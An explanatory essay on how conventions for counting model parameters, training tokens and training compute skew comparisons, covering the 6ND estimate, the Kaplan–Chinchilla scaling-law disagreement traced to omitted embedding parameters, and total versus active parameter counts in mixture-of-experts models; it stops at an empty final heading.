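# How reporting conventions for model size and compute skew capability comparisons

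## What model size, training tokens and training compute measure

A large language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps as the model processes text collected mostly from the web. Three quantities describe the scale of this process: the number of parameters (N), the amount of text processed, measured in training tokens (D), and the amount of arithmetic performed, called training compute (C). Companies quote these figures when they release a model, forecasters extrapolate them, and some laws regulate models based on their training compute.

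Model size, training tokens and training compute are all counts, and each depends on a rule about what to include. Developers and researchers follow different rules and often do not state them, so two figures with the same name can measure different things. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies behind commercial models seldom publish every element of a model and its training. Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, is now far from the frontier, but Meta published enough about it for anyone to check the arithmetic behind its figures.

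### Parameters, tokens and tokenizers

A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, nearly all parameters are in matrices (large grids of numbers) arranged in layers. The model turns an input into a prediction by multiplying it by these matrices, layer after layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and about 70 billion parameters.

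The input is a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens using a vocabulary that the developer fixes before training. One common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. Van Duijn and colleagues split the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into 6 tokens by words and punctuation, 7 by word parts ("Leiden" becomes two tokens), and 30 by characters.

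The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a training set of 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so it splits the same English text into about a fifth fewer tokens. The training token count, D, normally includes repeats, so a page the model processes twice counts twice. In the 1.4-trillion-token run described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but never reached most of the news collection.

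Two tables connect tokens to the rest of the model. The embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and converts each incoming token into its row. The unembedding table converts the model's final row of numbers into a score for every token that might come next. Each table has as many parameters as the vocabulary size times the length of a row, called the model's width. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 128,000 and a width of 8,192 for Llama 3 70B, so each table has about 1.05 billion parameters and the pair has 2.1 billion, or 3% of the model. The 8-billion-parameter version has the same vocabulary and half the width, and the pair makes up 13% of that model. Kaplan and colleagues excluded these tables from the parameter count N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

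### Training stages and loss

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text and the training program adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training follows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines it as "any model training that happens outside of pre-training". For Llama 3, this meant several rounds of training on example answers and on human preferences between answers. Published token counts often cover only pretraining. Meta's model card for Llama 3 70B lists "15T+" tokens of pretraining data, a count that excludes the more than 10 million human-annotated examples used later.

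Loss is the usual score for pretraining, and lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token before seeing it, averaged over all tokens in a text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Because loss is averaged over tokens, changing the tokenizer changes the loss even if the model predicts the underlying text equally well. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of their fitted constants depend on the tokenizer and so "do not have a fundamental meaning".

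### From parameters and tokens to operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations in a training run, meaning additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. One such operation is a FLOP. The standard estimate, which Kaplan and colleagues set out in 2020, needs only the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the program multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter and 2N for the whole model.

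The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. To improve the parameters, the program works backwards from the loss through the layers and calculates two things at every matrix: how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter, which determines the adjustment, and how it would respond to a change in each incoming number, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculation. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, writes both as matrix multiplications of the same size as the forward one. Each takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the backward pass takes 4N operations per token and the two passes together take 6N. Multiplying 6N by the number of training tokens gives the estimate of training compute.

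For a model with 70 billion parameters, 6N is 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 15 trillion tokens. The same calculation for the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. Because the figures agree so closely, Meta probably used the same formula, so the match is weak evidence that the formula gives the number of operations the chips performed.

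Hoffmann and colleagues made a better check by adding up the operations component by component for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals ranged from 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. Some of the gap comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the passage. Part of that step uses no parameters, so 6ND misses it, and the computation it takes per token grows with the length of the passage. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling research by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), cautions that the approximation may fail for models built to handle very long texts. If N includes the embedding table, 6ND overcounts, because it counts the table in full even though looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic.

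FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP/s is a speed, but writers use "FLOPs" for both. Hoffmann and colleagues use it for the amount. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the amount as speed multiplied by time, C = τT, and then states the speed τ "in FLOPs". Meta reports 6.4 million chip-hours for pretraining Llama 3 70B, or 2.3 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Dividing the run's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that gives an average of about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which sounds like a speed but is an amount. It equals 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the Llama run took about 73,000 petaflop/s-days.

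### Scaling laws and compute-optimal training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, tokens or compute. The best-known form is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are so small, returns diminish quickly, and doubling N removes only about a fifth of the second term.

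Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed budget of compute forces a choice between a larger model and more text. A model is compute-optimal if it has the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for its budget. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for this point by fixing the budget and training models of several sizes. The small ones lacked capacity, the large ones used up the budget before they had processed enough text, and the best lay in between. The result became a rule of thumb of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. (Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models.)

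To test the finding, they trained a model called Chinchilla on what they describe as the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Putting both models into the fitted formula shows where the gain should come from:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
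| Penalty for finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss a little compared with Gopher's, but its additional training data lowers it by much more. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla used 17% more training compute as estimated by 6ND, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because cutting its training data to 1.2 trillion tokens to make compute equal would raise its predicted loss by less than 0.01.

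A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of training compute, ignoring the compute needed to run it afterwards. Llama 3 70B had about 214 training tokens per parameter, more than ten times the rule of thumb. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta trained its smaller models for much longer than was compute-optimal because they then perform better for the same amount of compute at inference. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ severalfold in size.

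### Comparing, forecasting and regulating

People use model size, training tokens and training compute to compare models, to forecast what larger training runs will produce, and to decide when legal duties begin. A different kind of error is acceptable for each use.

Small differences in how compute is counted mostly don't affect comparisons. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, ranks open models by 6ND (six times parameters times training tokens), and its figures range from 1.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Across that range, a 10% difference in what is counted changes almost nothing. The choice of which parameters to count can matter much more. Trinity Large is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The paper counts the 13 billion active parameters and gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would have given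 a figure 31 times as large.

Researchers forecast performance by fitting a law to small training runs and extending it to large ones, so the size of an error matters less than whether it stays proportionally the same across scales. If everyone undercounts compute by 10% at every scale, the curve shifts sideways but keeps its slope, and the forecast still holds. Leaving out the embedding table distorts the forecast more, because the table's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow. One embedding table holds 28% of the parameters in the smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues checked (73 million parameters, a width of 640 and a vocabulary of 32,000), but only 1.5% in Llama 3 70B. The omission changes the curve's slope, and in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the disagreement between those two studies to it.

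Where a law attaches duties to a fixed number of FLOP, a small difference in counting can determine whether the law covers a model close to the threshold. Gopher's training run has at least three totals: 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP by 6ND, 5.76 × 10^23 in its developers' original account, and 6.3 × 10^23 by the more detailed method of Hoffmann and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues judged such differences too small to affect their analysis, and they were right for fitting a curve across several orders of magnitude. But a law with a threshold of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would cover Gopher under their method and not under the other two.

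*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, leaves out the compute spent on fine-tuning after pretraining, on the grounds that it is hard to estimate and only a small fraction of the total. The difference would not be visible on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude. In a legal filing, however, the same omission could determine whether a developer has to report at all, and the error grows as developers spend more on the later stages of training.

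A reader who knows which convention a paper uses can often correct for it, but papers often don't state it. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 do not explain how they counted parameters or training FLOP.

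## How leaving out embedding parameters changed scaling laws

Kaplan et al. (2020) and Hoffmann et al. (2022), usually called the Chinchilla study, both asked how large a model should be for a given amount of training compute, and they got conflicting answers. Both fitted a power law, N ∝ C^a, where N is model size and C is training compute, so multiplying compute by k multiplies the best model size by k^a. Kaplan et al. estimated a at 0.73, and Hoffmann et al. estimated it at 0.50. Since C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, D must grow as C^(1−a), which gives exponents of 0.27 and 0.50 for tokens.

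The gap between the two recommendations widens as budgets grow. Suppose a developer's best small model has 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and the developer then gets 1,000 times more compute:

| | Kaplan (a = 0.73) | Chinchilla (a = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in model size | 155 times | 32 times |
| Growth in training tokens | 6.5 times | 32 times |
| New model size | 155 billion | 32 billion |
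| New training tokens | 129 billion | 632 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.8 | 20 |

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kaplan's law, which has the larger exponent, influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and of several later models. The law gives a model size of 1.3 billion parameters for one petaflop/s-day of compute, and this size grows with compute C as C^0.73. For Chinchilla's training compute, it gives about 820 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

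Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had caused the disagreement. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this decay to the length of each run. Two groups tested the explanation in 2024, and both found that decay mattered much less than how Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters.

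### Why the omission bends the slope

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of the parameter count, N. Because they calculated compute, C, as 6ND, they left it out of C as well. Pearce and Song calculated how this changes the exponent, using only information in the two original papers.

The layers of a transformer hold about 12 × layers × width² parameters, while the embedding table holds vocabulary × width. Designers usually make a model deeper as they make it wider, and Kaplan's results suggest a sensible ratio of about 40 units of width per layer. With that ratio fixed, the number of parameters in the layers grows with the cube of the width, so doubling the width gives the layers eight times as many parameters and the table only twice as many.

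If N stands for the parameters outside the table, the width is proportional to N^(1/3), and so is the table:

total parameters = N + ωN^(1/3)

The constant ω depends on the vocabulary size and the ratio of width to depth. For Chinchilla's models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Pearce and Song estimated it at 47,491. When they fitted the exponent as well, they got 0.34, close to the expected one third.

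Next they put this total into the Chinchilla loss formula and solved for the N that gives the lowest loss at each level of compute, with the table missing from both N and C. The answer is a curve, not a power law, so its exponent depends on the size of the models. The table below applies their formulas at six sizes, using constants that the research organisation Epoch AI obtained when it refitted the Chinchilla data:

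| Parameters outside the table | Table's share of the total | Exponent at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 4.5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1.0% | 0.52 |

With the table included, the same constants give an exponent of 0.51 at every size.

Part of the distortion is arithmetic. Suppose two models have 1 million and 100 million parameters outside the embedding table, and 5.7 million and 122 million in total. Each is trained on 20 tokens per total parameter. With the embedding table included, size grows 21-fold from the smaller model to the larger and compute grows 451-fold, so size scales as compute to the power of 0.50. Without the table, size grows 100-fold and compute about 2,120-fold, which raises the exponent to 0.60.

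Leaving out embedding parameters also changes which model size looks best for a given compute budget. In a very small model, increasing the layers' parameters by 1% increases the total by only about a third of a percent, so loss falls less than the counted growth would suggest. At small budgets, this makes smaller models trained on more text look like the better choice. The bias fades at larger budgets, where the layers make up most of the parameters, so the apparent best size grows faster with compute than it should.

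Kaplan's models had from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, so the study covered the whole region where the exponent is too high. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 model sizes across that range and fitted a single power law to the best results. They got an exponent of 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with Chinchilla's original ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

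The simulation assumes that the Chinchilla loss formula holds for models with fewer than a thousand parameters outside the embedding table, although the Chinchilla models that Pearce and Song used to estimate ω start at 44 million. They therefore also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table. With a good learning rate for each model, the all-parameter exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 when they changed the learning-rate schedule. Using one learning rate for all five raised it to 0.58. These results support the explanation, but the models are tiny, and each processed only 16 tokens at a time.

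Leaving out embedding parameters also affects forecasts of loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute as C^−0.057. In Epoch AI's refit of Chinchilla, the reducible loss, meaning the part above the unavoidable minimum, falls as C^−0.178. With 1,000 times more compute, total loss falls by 33% under Kaplan's law, and reducible loss falls by 71% under the Chinchilla law. When Pearce and Song left embedding parameters out of their simulated data and fitted Kaplan's formula, which has no term for the minimum loss, the exponent was −0.069 or −0.066, depending on the constants. Much of the disagreement about loss therefore also comes from how parameters are counted and which formula is fitted.

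### What new training runs showed

Porian and colleagues took the experimental route, with more than 900 training runs. They trained 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They began with a close copy of Kaplan's method and changed one thing at a time:

| Method | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
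| Copy of Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the output table | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The copy gives a figure well above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates.

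Applying the output table, or unembedding, takes a full matrix multiplication, while using the input table only requires looking up a row. Leaving out the output table excluded 93.5% of the parameters in the smallest model and 8.4% in the largest. Pearce and Song described their correction as adding embeddings, and Porian and colleagues described theirs as adding the last layer's compute, but both corrected counts consist of the layers plus one vocabulary-sized table.

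Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model. That was at least as much text as the best small runs needed in total, so small models had to train on extra text to finish warmup. This made the best model size look too small at low compute budgets and made it seem to grow too steeply as budgets rose. Porian and colleagues fixed the problem by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

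The last correction is to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Kaplan's batches held about 524,000 tokens, so the best small runs adjusted the parameters only a few hundred times. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one smoothing setting separately for each model size brought the exponent to about 0.50. This final version used a constant learning rate, so Hoffmann and colleagues' result cannot require the learning-rate decay they had suspected was important.

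Because the final version dropped decay, the effect of tuning is best measured from the line before decay. Measured this way, counting the output table explains 38% of the total fall on RefinedWeb, and warmup and tuning explain 31% each. On OpenWebText2, the shares are 48%, 28% and 25%, respectively. The shares depend somewhat on the order of the corrections. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but went back to Kaplan's count and warmup, the exponent was 0.717, so tuning accounts for slightly more of the gap if it comes first.

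That 0.717 is also the fairest figure to compare with the work of Pearce and Song, who set out to explain 0.73 and attributed nearly all of the excess to counting. The new runs suggest that the long warmup caused part of it. I would trust the training runs over the simulation here, because the simulation has no warmup and so could not have shown its effect.

Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which could have favoured the Chinchilla answer. They checked how much perfect tuning at other ratios might change their result and judged the effect small. When they extended their final law to Chinchilla's compute budget, more than 20,000 times their largest, it also gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

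They also tested the 6ND estimate, which leaves out part of the arithmetic of attention. Adding the missing part raised the effective size of their models by 10% to 21% but barely changed the exponents, because the missing share was similar at every size. Leaving out the output table did distort the exponent, because its share fell from 93.5% to 8.4% over the same range of sizes.

### Three later studies

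Work since 2024 gives a more mixed picture of how much the count matters. The clearest case for its importance comes from Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*. Spiking models pass on-or-off pulses between their units instead of continuous values, which could save energy on specialised chips. The study trained models with 58 million to 1.04 billion parameters at four compute budgets, and the two vocabulary tables made up between 15% and 67% of each model. The same set of runs gave three different exponents:

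| Parameters counted | Exponent | Tokens per parameter at the smallest budget | At the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 0.748 | 25.1 | 4.7 |
| Layers and output table | 0.624 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| Layers and both tables | 0.556 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

This spread covers most of the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla, with no change in the data or architecture. The ratios of tokens to parameters differ just as much. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. The best run at the smallest budget had slightly more than that under one way of counting parameters and about a quarter of it under another.

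The exponent estimates are fragile because they are fitted to only four budgets. When one budget is dropped at a time, the exponent for both tables varies between 0.532 and 0.615. The exponent for the output table alone shifts in the same direction each time, so the gap between the two stays between 0.06 and 0.07. The effect of the count can therefore be estimated much more precisely than the exponent itself.

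Saunders and colleagues prefer 0.556 and conclude that spiking models should grow in much the same way as ordinary transformers. This conclusion rests on mismatched counts, because their total includes two embedding tables while the totals in both 2024 studies include one. Porian and colleagues also read the Chinchilla paper as counting only the output table in the method that the spiking study copied. Counting that way gives an exponent of 0.62, noticeably further from 0.50.

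Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the definition of model size makes little difference. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. All six ways they tried of counting model size, which included zero, one or two vocabulary tables, with or without attention, produced a reasonable law.

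The number of hyperparameter combinations they tried mattered far more. Hyperparameters are settings, such as learning rate and batch size, that a developer chooses before training. With 4 random combinations per model size, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. A law appeared with 64 and became accurate with 256. This search matters most for small models, because only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Kaplan's study used one batch size and one warmup for all its models, which fits the finding that tuning and warmup together explain more than half of its error.

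The third study, *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), leaves embeddings out on purpose. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained about 1,000 models to develop a scaling law called Farseer. In Farseer, unlike in the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of additional text can depend on the size of the model. Farseer predicted the performance of a 25.1-billion-parameter model, far larger than any used to fit it, with an error of 0.47%. Its average error over a set of such tests was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

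Farseer's accuracy shows that a law without embeddings can extrapolate well, but not that leaving them out improved its predictions. The study fitted both formulas to the same collection of models, so the difference in error most likely comes from the formulas. The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides better evidence for excluding embeddings because it compared three definitions of model size directly. Porian and colleagues report that DeepSeek predicted loss at large scale best with a count that included attention and left out the output table. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings for a similar reason, since doing so made their trends more consistent across models of different depths.

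### Why these results can all hold

Most of the conflict comes from comparing exponents with predictions of loss. Saunders and colleagues measured an exponent, which changed with how parameters were counted. Lourie and colleagues and the Farseer team mainly tested how well a formula predicted the loss of models it had not been fitted to. A formula can predict loss equally well under two ways of counting if its fitted constants change to compensate.

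For a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters (N), increasing N by 1% increases the total parameter count by about 0.66%. If the part of the loss due to finite model size falls with total size to the power 0.35, it therefore falls with N to the power 0.23. Both formulas give almost the same loss near that size, but a reader who compared the exponents without knowing which parameters each group counted would conclude that one group's models improved much faster with size.

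The compensation works only over a limited range. If loss depends on total size, a law fitted to N at 10 million parameters and extended eightfold predicts that 62% of the size penalty remains, when the correct figure is 57%. Extended a thousandfold, it predicts 20%, when the correct figure is 12%. The predictions in *Small-Scale Experiments* extend about eightfold beyond the largest fitted model, so the error stays modest. Lourie and colleagues warn against extrapolating much further, because fits to different samples of their runs gave widely different estimates of the lowest possible loss.

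Farseer extrapolates to much larger models, but it was also fitted to larger ones, including some with several billion parameters. With its vocabulary of 65,536 and a typical model shape, one embedding table would make up only about 1% of a 25.1-billion-parameter model. Including embedding parameters hardly changes N at that size, so an accurate prediction there is little evidence about whether counting them works better for small models.

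The larger a model's vocabulary, the larger the model must be before embedding parameters become a small share of the total. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one embedding table's share drops below 5% at about 0.9 billion total parameters. With 128,000 tokens, the vocabulary size of Llama 3, it drops below 5% only at about 7 billion. A fourfold larger vocabulary raises the threshold about eightfold because the table is four times as large at every width, and the layers have to grow enough to outweigh it. Developers have moved to larger vocabularies since Chinchilla, so whether embedding parameters are counted now matters at model sizes where it once didn't, including those of some small commercial models.

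Most scaling research uses models below that boundary. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion. Readers most need to know how parameters were counted when models are this small, but 15 of the papers don't explain it.

A label such as "non-embedding parameters" can also be ambiguous. Pearce and Song list the 2024 paper on MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, among those that follow Kaplan's count. Porian and colleagues list it among those that include the output table, as they do. Both could be right if the paper leaves out the input table but counts the output table. In the spiking study, that difference alone moved the exponent from 0.75 to 0.62.

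Researchers have not agreed on a standard. Pearce and Song recommend reporting total parameters, partly because embeddings store useful information about language. Lourie and colleagues count the output table and attention but not the input table, so that N matches the arithmetic per token. Their count is better for dividing up a compute budget, because the input table takes almost no arithmetic. For comparing published results, the choice of count matters less than whether a paper reports the model's vocabulary size, width, number of layers, context length (how many tokens the model processes at once) and whether input and output share a table. A reader can use those five facts to convert any of these counts into the others.

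## What a model's advertised parameter count includes

Developers can include or leave out several parts of a model when they advertise its size, and vocabulary tables are one of them. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), its Qwen Team gives the model 125 billion parameters, of which each token uses 6 billion, plus separate tables with another 51 billion. *Millie 2* (2026), a paper on running the same model on phones, gives the size as 177 billion in its title. A module that speeds up text generation brings the total to about 180 billion. These figures are all correct, but a reader who saw only one could think the model was small or fairly large, depending on the figure.

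### Routing, memory and compute

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts: attention, and a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through all the parameters of both. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts instead. (Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.)

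A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them:

1. The router multiplies the token's current row of numbers by a small matrix, which produces a score for every expert in the layer.
2. It selects the experts with the highest scores. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it selects 10 out of 512.
3. The selected experts process the token, and so does a shared expert that runs for every token.
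4. The layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. The next layer has its own router and makes a new choice.

A router may send most tokens to a few experts if nothing prevents it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's remedy. The router adds a correction to each expert's score when selecting experts, and the training program adjusts the corrections after every step according to how many tokens each expert has received.

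Nearly all of a model's parameters can be in its experts. Each expert in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has three matrices of 2,560 by 640, or 4.9 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 48 layers, the total is 120.8 billion. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) derives the same figure from the model's configuration. A token uses only 2.4 billion of these parameters. The rest of the main model has about 4.9 billion, so counting all of it would give 7.3 billion active parameters, more than the advertised 6 billion. The advertised figure fits if the Qwen Team left out the input and output vocabulary tables, which have 0.64 billion parameters each. If so, the question in scaling research of whether to count embedding parameters also applies to active counts.

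The number of active parameters determines most of the arithmetic per token. The forward pass takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs roughly 12 billion operations per token, while a dense model with 125 billion parameters would need 250 billion.

The memory a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on its total parameter count, because the router chooses experts only when a token reaches it, so all of them have to be available. Serving many users at once brings more of the experts into use. If the router assigned 256 tokens to experts evenly and at random, those tokens would use about 99% of the experts in a layer.

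A developer can increase a model's total parameter count by adding experts, without increasing the compute used per token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 256 routed experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. The additional experts account for roughly 170 billion of its 688 billion parameters, but the active count stayed at 33 billion.

### Names and announcements

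Early mixture-of-experts models were usually known by their total parameter counts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GShard, a Google model from 2020, with more than 600 billion parameters but no settled count of active parameters.

The name of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in 2023, gives neither its total nor its active parameter count. The name suggests 56 billion parameters (8 × 7 billion), but the model has 46.7 billion, because only the feed-forward blocks are replicated into eight experts per layer, while the attention parameters are shared. Each token uses two experts per layer, so 12.9 billion parameters are active for each token.

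Many later model names give both total and active parameter counts. Qwen3 235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists both counts for 75 open-weight models, with active shares from 2.9% to 20.8%. Rounding can still make the active count in a name inaccurate. LFM2.5 8B-A1B has 1.5 billion active parameters, 50% more than the 1 billion in its name.

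Model names that give only the total parameter count can be badly misleading about relative compute. The names of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B suggest a sixfold difference. Raschka lists them with 117 billion and 21 billion total parameters, but 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion active ones, so the larger model needs only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token.

The largest open-weight model of 2026 was also announced with only its total parameter count. In its launch post, Kimi (2026) described Kimi K3 as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and the first open "3T-class" one. Kimi wrote there that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts but didn't give the number of active parameters. It added that number, 104 billion, in the model card.

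These are the largest open-weight models of 2026 for which Raschka gives both counts, with one model for each pair of figures:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion |
| Ling 2.6 | April | 1 trillion | 63 billion |
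| Kimi K2.6 | April | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Inkling | July | 975 billion | 41 billion |
| Muse Spark Open | October | 816 billion | 42 billion |

Models rank differently by total parameters than by parameters used per token. Ling 2.6 has fewer parameters than DeepSeek V4-Pro but uses more of them per token, and it uses twice as many per token as Kimi K2.6, which has the same total. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the headline figure for Mistral Large 4, whose weights came out in October, is also 1 trillion. That figure alone doesn't show whether Large 4 takes as much compute to run as Ling 2.6 or as little as Kimi K2.6.

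### Embeddings and "effective" parameters

In very small models, embeddings can account for most of the parameters. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* divides the model's 270 million parameters into 170 million for embeddings and 100 million for the layers. The embedding share is this large because the model uses the same 256,000-token vocabulary as the rest of the Gemma 3 family. In the 27-billion-parameter version, embeddings make up about 5% of the total.

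Kaplan's count, which excludes embedding parameters, would make Gemma 3 270M a 100-million-parameter model. Google's larger figure is still reasonable because Gemma 3 uses the same 170-million-parameter embedding table for input and output, so the table adds to computation as well as memory use.

Google advertised parameter counts well below the totals for Gemma 3n, its 2025 family of models for phones and laptops. The names E2B and E4B refer to 2 billion and 4 billion "effective" parameters, but the models have 5 billion and 8 billion in total, according to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n*.

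Much of the difference comes from per-layer embeddings. Besides the usual input table, Gemma 3n has a table for each layer that gives the layer a short row of numbers for each token. The model only looks up rows in these tables, so they can stay outside the fast memory of the accelerator, the chip that runs the model. That memory is often the tightest limit on a phone.

Whether a user gets this saving depends on the software. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* says that the models "can operate" with the reduced set of parameters, but that standard execution of E2B loads more than 5 billion. NVIDIA's *Gemma 3n e4b-it Overview* lists E4B at 4 billion parameters, or about 6.8 billion with the per-layer tables, and says that standard software loads all of them into the accelerator's memory. The published sizes for E4B are 4, 6.8 and 8 billion parameters. The difference between the last two may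 come from the image and audio parts, which Google treats as separate groups of parameters.

The next generation, Gemma 4, mixed several naming styles in one family. Grootendorst, who works at Google DeepMind, introduced it as four models: E2B, E4B, 31B and 26B A4B. The "4B" refers to effective parameters in E4B but to active parameters in 26B A4B. E4B has 4.5 billion effective parameters and 8 billion in total, according to *Gemma 4 E2B & Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE)*, research notes by the developer tikikun. The 26B A4B model has 3.8 billion active parameters and 25.2 billion in total, so it takes about three times as much storage as E4B. According to a write-up of a Gemma 4 talk by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the effective figures do not measure memory use on a device.

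### Lookup tables in large models

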